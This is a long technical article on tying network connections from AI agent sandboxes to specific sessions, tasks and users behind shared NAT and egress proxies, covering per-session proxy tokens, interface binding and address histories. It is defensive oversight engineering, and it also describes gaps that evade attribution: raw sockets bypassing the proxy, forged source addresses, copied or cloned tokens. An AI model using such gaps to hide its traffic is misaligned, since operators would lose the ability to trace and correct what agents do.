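# Attributing network flows to individual agent sessions behind shared egress and NAT

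## What is lost when many agent sandboxes share one address

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools: the model writes a command, a program carries it out, and the output goes back to the model, which writes the next command. A good many of those commands open network connections, to fetch a web page, say, or to install a software package. Attributing network flows to agent sessions means taking the record of one such connection and tying it to the run of the agent that made it, and through that run to a job and to whoever asked for it. (Security people also use "attribution" for working out which person or state stands behind an attack. That is a different problem.)

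Few agents have a machine and a public address to themselves, so attributing a network flow to one agent takes more than bookkeeping. Operators run model-written commands in sandboxes, which are isolated containers or virtual machines, and put many sandboxes on each physical host. *Tide* (2026), a paper on memory use in agent virtual machines, describes the usual cloud arrangement, in which each agent gets a microVM (a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel) and one host serves the agents of many customers. The sandbox service in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead runs each sandbox as a disposable pod, the unit in which the container manager Kubernetes schedules work. DSec, the platform on which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trains its agents, hosts more than 380,000 sandboxes at once, according to *DeltaBox* (2026).

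Public addresses are much scarcer. Blaxel's *Dedicated egress gateways*, a documentation page from a sandbox provider, gives a limit of 32,000 sandboxes per outgoing address, and customers who do not order a dedicated address use shared ones. Another provider, E2B, gives outsiders even less information. Its *egress ip ranges* explains that sandbox traffic leaves from temporary addresses that rotate, with no published list. In some regions those addresses fall inside Google Cloud's ranges, so a site that looks one up will identify Google but not E2B or the agent.

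### Sandboxes, sessions, tasks and users

An agent session is one continuous run of an agent, with its own transcript, from start to stop. The task is the job someone gave the session, and the user is the person or organisation it ran for. These units do not correspond one to one. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) notes that one task spawns several agents, sessions and subprocesses. A sandbox may also outlive its session and serve another; *DeltaBox* mentions a system for short cloud functions that repurposes sandboxes from one call to the next. Attributing a connection therefore requires both finding the sandbox behind it and consulting a session register, a table of which session, task and user each sandbox served, with start and end times.

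An ordinary packet's source and destination don't show which agent acted, for whom, or for which task. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in the white paper *Agentic Communication Networks* that an agent is not the same thing as a host, device or user, because it can run across several machines and act for different people under different authority. One remedy they discuss for future networks is to add agent and task identifiers to packets, but anyone running agents on today's networks has to recover this information from logs.

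### Flows, translation and tunnels

An IP address identifies the machine a packet is sent to, and a port, a number from 0 to 65,535, identifies the program on that machine that should receive it. A connection is identified at any one point on its path by its five-tuple, which consists of the protocol, source address, source port, destination address and destination port.

A flow record depends on where the traffic is observed. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013), the standard for sending flow data out of network equipment, defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during a certain interval and share certain properties. These properties are traditionally the five-tuple. A flow record summarises the flow, typically with its five-tuple, times and volume in bytes, but does not include its content. Two observation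 points produce two records of the same connection, and if a device between them rewrote an address, the five-tuples will not match.

Network address translation (NAT) does that kind of rewriting. *Traditional IP Network Address Translator (Traditional NAT)* (Srisuresh and Egevang, 2001) describes a basic form, which swaps a private address for a public one, and port translation, which lets many private machines use one public address at the same time. Shared sandbox traffic depends on port translation, so "NAT" means that form from here on. In the paper's worked example, a machine at the private address 10.0.0.10 opens a connection from port 3017. The router replaces this address and port with the public address 138.76.28.4 and port 1024, which it has not assigned to any other connection. It stores the pairing so that it can send replies back to the right machine.

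When the last connection that uses the pairing closes, the router may delete it. From then on, only a translation record, a log entry that links the internal address and port to the public ones, can separate 10.0.0.10 from its neighbours. Srisuresh and Egevang were frank about the price of the method, which they describe as "taking away the end-to-end significance of an IP address". Ports also come back into use. At Blaxel's ratio a NAT would have about two port numbers per sandbox, so a port without a time identifies nobody. (Readers of the standards should beware of one word: in NAT documents a "session" is a network connection, not the run of an agent.)

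A forward proxy also hides the sandbox, by making outbound connections on behalf of its clients. An egress proxy does this for sandboxes and logs the connections. Encrypted web traffic usually passes through the proxy using the HTTP method CONNECT. The client first opens a connection to the proxy over TCP, which delivers a stream of bytes reliably and in order. It then sends a CONNECT request, whose target is only a host and a port, such as server.example.com:443, according to MDN's *CONNECT request method*. The request can also carry a credential in a Proxy-Authorization header. The proxy opens its own TCP connection to that host, returns a status code in the 200s if this succeeds, and then copies bytes blindly in both directions. The client and the site set up TLS, the web's standard encryption, inside this tunnel, and the proxy doesn't have the key.

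Cloudflare's *A Primer on Proxies* (2022) explains that a proxy has two independent TCP connections, one on each side, and passes only the byte stream between them, not the packets. This separation is central to attributing traffic that goes through a proxy.

### One connection, hop by hop

Most deployments use one of two layouts. In layout A, the platform routes the sandbox's packets through a NAT, which translates their addresses. In layout B, a proxy terminates the sandbox's connection and opens its own to the destination.

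In layout A, a process in the sandbox opens a connection, and the sandbox's kernel picks a source port. A monitor inside the sandbox could record the process and its command line, which someone could later match to a tool call in the transcript, but the packet contains neither. The packet leaves through a virtual network interface connected to a bridge, a software switch on the host. If each sandbox has its own interface, the host can identify at this point which sandbox sent the packet without trusting any field in it. The host then routes the packet onward and discards its link-layer frame, and the next machine cannot determine which of the host's interfaces the packet arrived on. The internal five-tuple survives until the NAT, which replaces the source address and port. Some hosts translate packets before they reach the NAT at the network's edge, and each translation then needs its own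 record.

Layout B loses more of the five-tuple but can keep more of the identity. *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, by simedw, an engineer at the company V7, describes a working version in which each agent run has its own bridge, with firewall rules that allow connections only to the proxy's address and port. The firewall matters for attribution as well as security, because programs may ignore the proxy settings inside a sandbox, and a connection that bypassed the proxy would not appear in its log. The sandbox also cannot look up host names, so it passes them to the proxy, which does the lookup and logs the name the agent's program actually requested.

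Two identifiers for the sandbox reach simedw's proxy. Each run's proxy address contains a short-lived token, which the client sends with every CONNECT request. A single proxy process also listens on many gateway addresses, one per bridge, so the address that receives a connection indicates the sandbox even if the token is missing or wrong. Neither identifier reaches the outside site, which receives a new connection from the proxy's address, with a source port unrelated to the one in the sandbox.

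| Point on the path | Layout A: routed and translated | Layout B: through a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the sandbox | Process and command available locally. Five-tuple runs from sandbox to site. | Process and command available locally. Five-tuple runs from sandbox to proxy; the CONNECT request names the site. |
| Host bridge | Keeps the five-tuple. The arrival interface identifies the sandbox. | The same. |
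| Host | Keeps the five-tuple; drops the link-layer frame and with it the interface. | The same, and passes only traffic bound for the proxy. |
| NAT or proxy | Rewrites source address and port. Keeps protocol, destination and content. | Drops the whole inner five-tuple and the proxy credential. Keeps the byte stream, if it does not decrypt. |
| Destination | Receives the shared public address and a translated port. | Receives the proxy's public address and a port from the proxy side. |

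The bottom row of the table is nearly the same for both layouts, so an operator can't tell from an outside complaint which one produced the traffic. An operator may also combine them by putting the proxy behind a NAT. Tracing the traffic then requires a translation record to link the public port to the proxy's connection, and a proxy log to link that connection to the sandbox.

Proxies also complicate the counting. Cloudflare explains that an HTTP/2 client can run many CONNECT tunnels inside one connection to the proxy, while the proxy opens a separate TCP connection to the destination for each tunnel. One flow record on the inside may then correspond to dozens on the outside. Some proxies also decrypt traffic. The one simedw uses terminates TLS itself, so its log can include the requested page and method as well as the host name, but the outside site then receives the proxy's TLS handshake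 instead of the sandbox program's.

### Two directions of search

An operator who finds something alarming in a session's transcript wants to know which flows that session made. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) lists the analysis of misbehaviour among the requirements of a platform of its kind. That analysis starts from a known session and traces its flows, so an incomplete list understates what the agent reached.

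When someone outside complains about a flow, the operator has to work in reverse, from the flow to the one session that made it. The danger is a confident wrong answer, which implicates a user who had nothing to do with the flow. If the records cannot tie a flow to exactly one session, it is an unattributed flow, and leaving it that way is better than guessing.

Neither the affected site nor the model provider can usually attribute harmful traffic alone. The site has the traffic and the harmful actions, the provider has logs tied to accounts, and nothing connects the two, a problem Chocron and colleagues call the observability gap. Their example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately found anomalous activity in one of its own evaluations. The attack was attributed only when the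 two investigations were brought together.

In their proposed method, an authorised party plants a distinctive string in content that the agent will read, and the model company searches its logs for that string within a narrow time window. This requires no network records, so it suits agents that run on somebody else's machines, where the model company cannot see the traffic. It works only while the agent is still reading. A platform that hosts the sandboxes itself is better placed, since it can hold both the network logs and the session register and can attribute a connection that ended last week.

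### Why the host's address does not settle it

One lookup is enough to attribute a flow from an ordinary server, because the server keeps its address for months and an inventory lists its owner. A document on address sharing in the RFC Archive notes that the public address also used to be enough for outside parties making an abuse or public-safety request. When many machines share an address, it no longer is. *Deterministic Address Mapping to Reduce Logging in Carrier-Grade NAT Deployments* (Donley, Grundemann and colleagues, 2014) discusses internet providers that put many households behind one address and must map the public address and port back to the internal ones for every connection. A provider can then use its connection records to trace the internal address to a subscriber, whereas on a sandbox platform that address leads only to whatever was running there at the time.

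*How Netflix Accurately Attributes eBPF Flow Logs* (2025), sysdesign-wiki's summary of a Netflix engineering post, describes attribution errors that arose with ordinary workloads. Netflix's old system learned about address changes from a stream of events. If the event for a reassignment came late, the system kept crediting the address's traffic to the previous holder. For Zuul, the gateway that handles all traffic entering Netflix's cloud, about 40% of the dependencies in the flow logs were wrong. Waiting 15 minutes for late events reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Some containers also shared their host's IPv4 address and could be distinguished only by local port. The 40% figure covers dependencies between services, not individual flows, so it does not transfer directly to agents. Still, a platform that replaces its sandboxes after every task gives late events many more chances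 to cause misattribution.

Some sandboxes run for a long time. The DSec report calls agent sandboxes stateful and long-lived, and *Tide* describes users who leave tasks running for hours. Longer-lived sandboxes make attribution easier because addresses are reassigned less often. But a platform that saves a sandbox's state and restores it after an interruption may restore it at a different address, leaving one session with two addresses.

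*Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across clouds and devices, can bind an agent to a dedicated address where the network permits it, using IPv6, which has far more addresses than the older IPv4. Giving each agent its own public address this way would remove the translation step for any site reachable over IPv6. The operator would still need to know which session held the address when the traffic was sent.

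### An example to carry forward

For example, an operator using layout A might have 252 sandbox slots, numbered 0 to 251. Each slot has a fixed internal address, from 10.20.0.1 for slot 0 to 10.20.0.252 for slot 251, so successive sandboxes in a slot use the same address. All sandboxes reach the internet through one NAT with the public address 203.0.113.10. An outside site reports a connection from 203.0.113.10, port 41873, at 14:03:07 UTC.

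The operator can confirm that the address is its own, which leaves 252 candidate slots. Port 41873 is from the public side of the NAT, so a search for it in flow records from the inside may find nothing or, worse, match an unrelated sandbox whose own source port happened to be 41873. The time narrows the candidates only if the site's clock and the operator's clock agree closely enough. If a slot passed from one sandbox to another around 14:03, either could be implicated.

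Tracing the report to a user requires matching the public address and port to an internal address, then to a sandbox, a session, and finally a task and user. Each method supplies a different part of this mapping.

| Method | Link it supplies | Layout |
|---|---|---|
| Per-sandbox proxy credential | From a line in the proxy log to one sandbox, provided no two sandboxes share the credential | B |
| Interface, internal address or workload identity (a short-lived cryptographic identity for a running program) | From a connection at the host or proxy to one sandbox | A and B |
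| NAT translation records or fixed port ranges | From public address, port and time to an internal address | A, and B where the proxy sits behind a NAT |
| Session register | From a sandbox at a given time to session, task and user | A and B |
| Joining of logs | From one record to the next, by shared fields and time, with a measured rate of error | A and B |
| TLS client fingerprints and traffic patterns | From a connection to the kind of program that opened it; narrows the candidates but seldom singles out a sandbox | A, and B where the proxy does not decrypt |
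| Complaint handling | From an outside party's report to an address, port and time that the operator can search for | A and B |

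## Giving each sandbox its own proxy credential

When sandboxes reach the internet through an egress proxy, the operator can require each one to authenticate with the Proxy-Authorization header before the proxy forwards its traffic. If each sandbox has a unique credential, the operator can trace every authenticated entry in the proxy log to one sandbox. Issuing a new credential for each session lets the operator trace an entry directly to the session, even if the sandbox served several sessions in a row.

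### From minting to revocation

The work begins in the control service, the operator's program that creates sandboxes and assigns sessions to them. When a session starts, this service mints a token, usually a JSON Web Token (JWT). A JWT is a short list of named fields, called claims, with a digital signature attached. Anyone who holds the token can read the claims, but nobody can alter them undetected without the signing key, which stays outside the sandbox. An invented example:

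```json
{
  "iss": "sandbox-control",
  "aud": "egress-proxy",
  "jti": "tok-5c1e90",
  "sandbox_id": "sbx-0412",
  "session_id": "ses-7731",
  "iat": 1780304400,
  "exp": 1780308000
}
```

The `iss` field identifies the issuer, `aud` the intended recipient, and `jti` the token itself. The `iat` and `exp` fields give the times of issue and expiry in seconds since the start of 1970, which here are 09:00 and 10:00 UTC on 1 June 2026.

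Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* (2026) prints a real token payload that its researchers found in Anthropic's hosted service for running agents. The payload contains IDs for the organisation, the session and the container, along with the permitted hosts, and it expires four hours after it is issued. If those claims were logged, an operator could trace a connection to a session and a customer without any other table. But every process in the sandbox can read them too. Pluto Security would prefer an opaque token, a random string that means nothing until the proxy looks it up. Attribution then depends on the lookup table, which the operator must keep for as long as the logs. The invented token above is a compromise, with IDs in the token and the user and task in the session register.

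The control service next writes the token into the user name and password part of the proxy address it gives the sandbox. At V7, simedw uses the form x:TOKEN@proxy:8080, where x is a filler user name. Anthropic's service uses the container ID as the user name. Different programs look for the proxy address in different environment variables, such as HTTPS_PROXY, and Pluto Security found the address repeated in ten of them.

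When a program in the sandbox makes a request, its HTTP library takes the user name and token from the proxy's address, joins them with a colon, encodes the result in base64 and sends it in the Proxy-Authorization header. Base64 writes bytes as text but doesn't encrypt them. The sample header in the HTTP standard, reproduced in Varnish Cache's *rfc9110 Varnish source references*, decodes to "hello:world". According to the standard, clients usually send the header only after the proxy has answered a first attempt with status 407 (authentication required). One connection can therefore leave two log lines, first a refused request with no user name and then a successful one with the user name. The refused attempt opened no outside connection, so it does not count as an unattributed flow.

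The proxy checks the token's signature, expiry time and intended recipient, and whether the control service has revoked it. V7's proxy calls back to the control service to verify the token. Under the standard, a proxy should answer 407 if the token is missing or invalid, and 403 if the token is valid but does not permit the request. An operator can attribute a 403 to a session because the proxy had a valid token when it refused the request.

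If the checks succeed, the proxy opens the outside connection and writes the claims into its log, but not the token itself. For the invented token, the entry might look like this, spread over several lines for reading:

```json
{
  "opened": "2026-06-01T09:12:44.318Z",
  "closed": "2026-06-01T09:12:51.902Z",
  "listener": "10.30.7.1:8080",
  "client": "10.30.7.2:49822",
  "listener_sandbox": "sbx-0412",
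  "token_sandbox": "sbx-0412",
  "session_id": "ses-7731",
  "token_id": "tok-5c1e90",
  "method": "CONNECT",
  "target": "files.example.com:443",
  "status": 200,
  "out_src": "203.0.113.20:52114",
  "out_dst": "198.51.100.7:443",
  "bytes_up": 2210,
  "bytes_down": 481337
}
```

Here `listener` is the proxy's address on this sandbox's own network, `client` is the sandbox's end of the connection, and `out_src` is the proxy's address and port on the outside connection. If there is no further NAT, a complaint from the outside site will include that port, so an operator whose proxy does not log it has little to search for, even with good credentials. The proxy should also write a log entry when the connection opens. Otherwise a tunnel that stays open for six hours will not appear in the log until it closes.

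The control service revokes the token when the session stops. Otherwise, a signed token would stay valid until it expired, and a process left behind in a reused sandbox could keep making connections attributed to the old session.

Choosing a token lifetime is difficult. *Security & limits*, a page from 21st.dev, another agent-hosting service, describes a token that expires before the sandbox can. This limits the use of a stolen token, but a session that outlasts its token needs a new one. A program normally reads its proxy address once, when it starts, so changing the environment doesn't affect a program that is already running. An operator with long sessions can issue long-lived tokens and rely on revocation, or run a small relay outside the sandbox that adds the current token to each request.

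### What one credential covers

For an encrypted site, the client sends its credential once, in the CONNECT request that opens the tunnel. The proxy then attributes everything in the tunnel to that credential, whether it is one download or a thousand API calls over two hours. Plain HTTP has no tunnel, so each request carries its own credential, even when several share a connection to the proxy.

| Traffic | When the credential arrives | What the proxy can log |
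|---|---|---|
| HTTPS without interception | Once, with CONNECT | Host, port, times and byte counts |
| HTTPS with interception | Once, with CONNECT | The same, plus the method, path, headers and status of each request |
| Plain HTTP | With each request | Method, full address, headers and status |

The proxy checks the credential only when a tunnel opens, so a tunnel opened at 09:59 with the invented token can continue long after the token expires at 10:00. Revoking the token does not close the tunnel either. When a session ends, the proxy must therefore close that session's tunnels and refuse new ones, particularly if another session is about to use the same sandbox.

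Without interception, the log is enough to tie a connection to a session, but often not enough to establish what the session did. If an entry shows a large upload to a code-hosting site, an investigator cannot tell whether the agent pushed to the user's own repository or to a stranger's. Interception provides that detail, but requests inside the tunnel do not repeat the Proxy-Authorization header, so the proxy has to store the claims when the tunnel opens and add them to the entry for every request it decrypts. Otherwise, only the connection entries will identify the session, not the much more detailed request entries.

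When traffic passes through two proxies, the second may not receive the sandbox's identity. Under the HTTP standard, the first proxy that expects credentials consumes the Proxy-Authorization header, although it may pass the header on if the two proxies authenticate clients together. The operator should verify and log the token at the proxy nearest the sandbox, or make sure the header reaches the proxy that does the logging.

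### Which deployed proxies identify the sandbox

Many sandbox proxies exist mainly to keep secrets away from the agent. The sandbox holds a dummy key, which the proxy replaces with the real key for the outside service. The proxy has to identify the destination to do this, but it doesn't have to identify the sandbox. A vendor's page about credential injection may therefore include little about attribution.

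V7's proxy does both jobs. Its token includes the customer and the rights of the run, with the per-sandbox listener as a second identifier. The control service pushes each run's settings to the proxy at the moment the run claims a sandbox, so the proxy does not have to discover the change later. (The account of this design appears under a handle. simedw (2025), in *Hello world*, gives the blogger's job as co-founder at V7 Labs, and The Org's *Simon Edwardsson*, a directory entry, lists Edwardsson as a co-founder of V7, so the author is very probably Edwardsson.)

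Other designs put different things in the token. 21st.dev's signed token contains the team, sandbox and user IDs, which are most of what an investigator needs. ZenML's *Credential Proxy* describes a separate token for each run, which is kept in the worker's proxy setting and gives access only to the proxy. *Authorization & Trust*, from the access-control company Permit, ties each token to one workflow. That identifies the kind of job, but two sandboxes running the same workflow can't be told apart unless each has its own token.

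*Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (Cloudflare, 2026) describes a way to identify sandboxes without a token. The sandbox's web requests go to a handler, a short program that the developer writes and that runs outside the sandbox on the same machine. The platform gives the handler the ID of the container that made each request. Cloudflare considers this link secure without authentication because it stays on one machine. The container ID is a better basis for attribution than a bearer token, which an agent could leak and which works for anybody who holds it. The design suits a company that runs both the sandboxes and the proxy, but not one whose sandboxes reach the proxy over a network.

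Cloudflare's sample code logs the method and address of a refused request but not the container ID, which the developer would have to add. The code sample in Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) also names the sandbox after a user ID. Two sessions for one user could then share a sandbox, and the developer would need the session register to tell them apart.

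LangSmith, a platform from LangChain, also runs its proxy outside the sandbox and sends web traffic through it without any action by the program inside. By default, the proxy injects stored keys. A developer can instead register a callback, an address that the proxy contacts to ask for a credential. The proxy's request includes a field identifying the sandbox and is signed, so the developer can check that the identification came from LangSmith. The proxy caches the credential and calls again only when it expires, so the callback's log records when credentials were issued but will miss most of the requests that used them. LangSmith decrypts only the traffic that matches an injection rule or callback, and passes other HTTPS through untouched.

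Docker's *Manage credentials* mostly covers how credentials are injected. A proxy on the user's machine overwrites the authentication header. Service keys are available to every sandbox by default, but the user can restrict a key to a named sandbox. To enforce that restriction, the proxy must be able to tell sandboxes apart. However, the network log that Docker documents gives aggregated summaries of requests, so it is poorly suited to finding a single connection at a particular second.

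In Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)*, sandboxes hold proxy tokens that select a provider key but do not identify a session. The setup program creates one token per provider key, so every sandbox that uses the same provider presents the same token, and replacing the tokens invalidates them in every running sandbox at once. Nous Research states that the proxy records the source sandbox when it refuses a destination, so the proxy must identify the sandbox by something other than the token.

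| Design | What the sandbox holds | What identifies the sandbox | Upstream credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| V7 | Signed token for each run | Token and listener | Injected by the proxy |
| 21st.dev | Signed token with team, sandbox and user | Token | Injected where a stored key matches |
| Cloudflare | No token | Container ID from the platform | Can differ for each sandbox |
| LangSmith | Dummy keys where programs need them | Identity field in the callback | Stored key, or a separate one through the callback |
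| Docker | Dummy key | Not described; the proxy can apply keys to one sandbox | Shared by default |
| Nous Research | One token per provider key | Not the token | Shared by all sandboxes |

Some designs divide the traffic more finely. OpenAI's coding agent Codex may run a separate proxy for each thread of work, according to a commit by Michael Bolin listed in *Commit graph* (2026). Each proxy takes whatever local port is free, so the port identifies the thread if someone records which thread used it. Codex also used to include an ID for each attempted call in the proxy credential. *Refactor network approvals to host/protocol/port scope (#12140)* removed this ID so that Codex could ask the user for approval once per destination instead of once per call. That simplification was reasonable for approvals, but such an ID could have linked a connection to a single step in the transcript, which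 a session token cannot do.

### Names that the client supplies

A simpler method is to have the agent give its name in a request header. Oktsec's *Per-Agent Egress Control* documents a header called X-Oktsec-Agent, which the client sets to a name such as "researcher". The proxy reads the header, applies the rules for that agent and removes the header before forwarding the request.

That procedure does not check the name. Any process that can reach the proxy can write "researcher", whether maliciously or because someone copied a configuration file. The header is also optional, and Oktsec applies its global rules to requests without one, so a program that omits it may still reach the internet and be logged without a name. A proxy that verifies signed tokens can refuse unsigned requests, and an agent cannot impersonate another by editing a field in its own token. Oktsec's published example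 also uses plain HTTP. For an encrypted site, the client would have to put the name in the CONNECT request, because a proxy that does not intercept traffic cannot read headers inside the tunnel.

A declared name can still be useful alongside a token. A token belongs to a sandbox or session, and any process in the sandbox can use it, so it can't distinguish two cooperating agents that share a sandbox, but their declared names might. The proxy should log the declared name in its own field, marked as the client's claim, and never let it override the verified ID.

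### How attribution by credential goes wrong

If an operator builds one proxy password into the sandbox image, every session authenticates with the same credential, so the credential in the log can't identify which session made a request. The operator can detect this mistake by counting the distinct token IDs in a day's log, which should be close to the number of sessions that used the network that day. A single ID that arrives through dozens of listeners is shared by the whole fleet. Issuing a separate token for each session fixes the problem. Until that is in place, the operator has to rely on the listener or the internal address to identify the session.

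Traffic can still be attributed to the wrong session when each sandbox has its own token, because a proxy token is a bearer credential. If sandbox A's token is copied to sandbox B, through a shared folder or a pasted configuration, the proxy logs B's traffic under A's session. This is worse than an anonymous entry because the record looks verified but identifies the wrong session. Signing the tokens does not help, since a copied token still has a valid signature.

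Tying each token to the interface it arrives on solves this problem. A proxy with one listener per sandbox can identify the sandbox from both the listener and the token. If the two IDs differ, the proxy refuses the connection and logs both. The attempt came from the listener's sandbox, while the credential came from the token's sandbox, whose user may have done nothing wrong. The invented log entry above records these IDs separately, as `listener_sandbox` and `token_sandbox`, so they can be compared.

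Pluto Security tested whether Anthropic's service binds each token to its container. The researchers presented one container's token from another container, and the proxy returned a 403. The token's `enforce_container_binding` claim was set to false, so the check must have been on the server's side. Pluto Security thinks it probably compares the connecting container's network address or identity with the container ID in the user name. A token alone is therefore not enough to judge a deployment, since anyone reading this one's claims would have expected a copy to work.

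Binding a credential to a sandbox's network interface is only as reliable as the proxy's knowledge of which interface a connection came from. If the host translates source addresses before the traffic reaches the proxy, or if sandboxes can forge them, checking the address against the credential proves little. Mutual TLS with a workload identity, such as one that follows the SPIFFE standard, avoids sending a reusable secret.

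Cloning a sandbox produces the same symptom even when the agent hasn't copied the token. Platforms save a running sandbox and restore it, sometimes many times, and the saved state includes the environment variables that hold the token. Every restored sandbox then presents the same ID. The sign of cloning is one token arriving through several listeners soon after a restore, with ordinary traffic on each. An operator can avoid most of this by saving the sandbox before it receives a token and creating one only when a session claims the sandbox.

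If a platform has to save a sandbox mid-session, the control service should issue a new token for each restored copy and revoke the old one. Programs running at the time of the save still have the old proxy address in memory, so their connections will fail until they restart. This is inconvenient but safe, because the proxy refuses the traffic instead of attributing it to the wrong session. Similarly, Nous Research labels its persistent containers so that a new session will not reuse one from before the tokens changed.

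Some programs ignore the proxy settings and so never send the credential. A few lines of Python can do this by opening a network socket directly, as simedw shows, and Nous Research lists raw sockets as something its proxy does not cover. If the network allows these direct connections, they appear in the host's flow records but not in the proxy log. V7's firewall blocks them and logs each attempt, which the operator can attribute using the sandbox's bridge.

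Two other methods remove the dependence on the program's settings. Anthropic's *Secure deployment* describes a container that has no network and can reach the outside only through a Unix socket, a connection point that appears as a file and leads to a proxy on the host. If each container has a separate socket, the operator can identify the container by its socket. Cloudflare and LangSmith instead redirect web traffic to the proxy regardless of the program's settings. LangSmith also lets other traffic, such as database connections, leave the sandbox if the rules permit it. This traffic has no HTTP header to carry a credential, so the operator also needs connection records for it.

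Finally, tokens end up in logs. The proxy address contains the token, so a program that prints its environment or quotes the address in an error message also prints the token. When an agent lists its environment variables, the token goes to the model and into the transcript. Docker warns that a secret typed on the command line ends up in the shell history and the list of process arguments, and so does a proxy address passed as an option. Operators can search for leaked JWTs by looking for "eyJ", which normally begins a JWT.

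The proxy needs to log only the token ID. When an operator views a token, Nous Research's tool shows just the beginning and end by default, and it restricts the log file to the account that owns it. Neither measure protects the copy in the transcript, so the operator also needs to give tokens short lifetimes, revoke them when the session ends and bind them to the sandbox's interface. A leaked token then works only from its original sandbox and only until the session ends, so it can do little harm to attribution.

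### Carrying the session into the outside service's log

The proxy does not forward its credential to the outside site, but if that site requires a key, the operator can give each session a different one. The sessions can then be told apart in the site's own log, even though the site's owner doesn't know what a session is.

Suppose the control service obtains key K-88 from an outside data service for session ses-7731 and records the key's ID in the session register. The proxy adds the key to that session's requests. Three weeks later, the data service reports that K-88 was used to delete forty records. The operator can find the session by looking up K-88 in the register, without needing a port number, a translation record or an exact time. This works even when the proxy sends requests from several sandboxes over one outgoing connection, in which case the port number can't identify the session.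 The data service can also block K-88 without cutting off everyone else who shares the IP address.

Cloudflare's sample code looks up the key by container ID before it forwards the request. LangSmith's callback can create a credential for each sandbox or each user. The callback receives the ID of the user who created the sandbox, unless the sandbox was created with a workspace or service key. A company that creates all its customers' sandboxes with a single service key will therefore have to find the customer from the sandbox ID.

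The key has to change when the session does. LangChain tells developers who inject temporary GitHub tokens to refresh them whenever they reuse a sandbox for a new run. It recommends this because the tokens expire, but the refresh also prevents the new run from acting with the old run's token. If a new session takes over the sandbox while the old key is still cached, the proxy may send the previous session's key. LangSmith caches a callback's answer for as long as the callback specifies, and Docker caches keys it fetches from other tools for 55 minutes by default.

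Some services make separate keys impractical because they limit the number of keys per account or log only the account, not the key. Amazon's cloud requires a signature computed over each request, so the proxy can't just replace a header. LangSmith's proxy computes the signature itself, but Nous Research's cannot, so its sandboxes must hold any Amazon credentials they use. When all sessions share one upstream credential, as with the Artifactory credential in the 2026 incidents, the upstream service's log can't be used to tell them apart.

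An agent may also use a key that the operator did not issue, such as one it found in a repository. 21st.dev's proxy forwards a request unchanged if no stored credential matches the destination, and Docker's proxy leaves client-supplied credentials in place on plain HTTP. The outside log then identifies the key's owner, who may have no connection with the session. An intercepting proxy can catch this by comparing each outgoing key's fingerprint with those of the keys the control service issued, and flagging any that don't match. Without interception, the operator still has the CONNECT entry, which ties the connection to the session but does not show whose key the agent used.

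## Identifying a sandbox by its interface, address or workload identity

A program in a sandbox can read and copy its proxy credential, but it normally can't choose which network interface its packets arrive on, which address the platform gives it, or which container the host's kernel lists it under. An operator can therefore use these facts to identify a sandbox even when the agent ignores its proxy settings or presents another sandbox's credential. The platform can also assign a cryptographic workload identity, which still works several machines away.

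All of this works only if the sandbox cannot reconfigure its own network. simedw assumes that the sandbox in V7's design is unprivileged, lacks the Linux permission to administer networks, and cannot use the host's network directly or change the host's firewall rules.

### One interface for each sandbox

The simplest arrangement is to give each sandbox its own virtual interface and address, and have the host drop any packet whose source address doesn't belong to the interface it came from. In the 252-slot example, slot 7 has the address 10.20.0.8, and a firewall rule on its interface accepts packets from that address, then logs and drops the rest.

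Without the rule, a sandbox in slot 7 could send packets under slot 8's address, and flow records further along would wrongly attribute them to slot 8. A forged TCP connection usually fails because the replies go to the address's real holder. UDP needs no connection setup or reply, so one forged packet is enough to create a false flow record. If sandboxes share a bridge, one may also be able to claim a neighbour's address and receive the replies, so the host has to check link-layer addresses as well. A separate bridge for each run, as at V7, avoids that problem.

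If a proxy has one listener per bridge, a sandbox on one bridge may be able to connect to the listener meant for another, because Linux by default accepts packets for any of the host's addresses on any interface. A firewall rule that checks only the port would allow this, so the rule should also check the listener's address. Before the proxy logs a sandbox ID, it should check that the client and listener addresses are on the same network. In the invented log entry for sandbox sbx-0412, the listener 10.30.7.1 and the client 10.30.7.2 are on the same small network. If that client connected to the listener 10.30.8.1, the proxy should refuse the connection and raise an alarm.

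V7 turns IPv6 off on each bridge because its IPv4 firewall rules do not apply to IPv6 packets. IPv6 would also complicate attribution. A machine can give itself several IPv6 addresses and change them during the day, so a table with one address per sandbox would miss some. An operator who needs IPv6 can assign each sandbox its own block of addresses and attribute any address in the block to that sandbox.

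An interface can also outlast the sandbox that used it. Some platforms recycle network namespaces, the kernel's separate sets of interfaces, addresses and routes, so a new sandbox inherits the old one's address. simedw found that gVisor, the sandboxing software in V7's setup, removes the address from the interface when it starts, so a recycled namespace needs its address and default route restored after each release. A platform with a similar step can record the change of sandbox then.

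Flow-recording software can include in each record the number of the interface on which the traffic arrived. Operators should turn this field on at the host, because the next machine on the path can't tell which host interface the traffic came in on.

### Why a pod address needs a time

Kubernetes gives each pod an address from a pool, usually one pool per node (the machine that runs the pods), and the address returns to the pool when the pod ends. Suppose a node runs 100 sandbox pods at a time, each for five minutes, from a pool of 254 addresses. It starts 20 pods a minute, so if it assigns addresses in order, it reuses each one after about 13 minutes. Over two hours, nine or ten different pods would hold the same address, so the address alone could not distinguish them.

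Looking the address up in Kubernetes afterwards is unreliable. A deleted pod is no longer listed, and a finished pod that nobody has deleted can still show its old address after a new pod has received it. The operator needs a separate history of addresses with start and end times. The best source is the node's network plugin, which assigns and releases the addresses. A central service that watches for changes receives them after a delay, and that kind of delay caused the errors at Netflix. The history should also record each pod's unique ID (UID), since a later pod can have the same name.

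Even when the timestamp is correct, more than one pod may share an address. Pods that use the host's network share the node's address. Many clusters also replace a pod's address with the node's when a packet leaves the cluster, so an egress proxy outside the cluster logs only the node's address. The operator can avoid this by putting the proxy inside the cluster or exempting traffic to the proxy from the translation.

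### Carrying the address past a load balancer

Large fleets often have a load balancer in front of several proxies. The balancer accepts the sandbox's connection and opens a separate connection to one of the proxies, which logs the balancer's address as the client. The proxy can no longer identify the sandbox by its address or interface, so a check that ties each token to an interface stops working.

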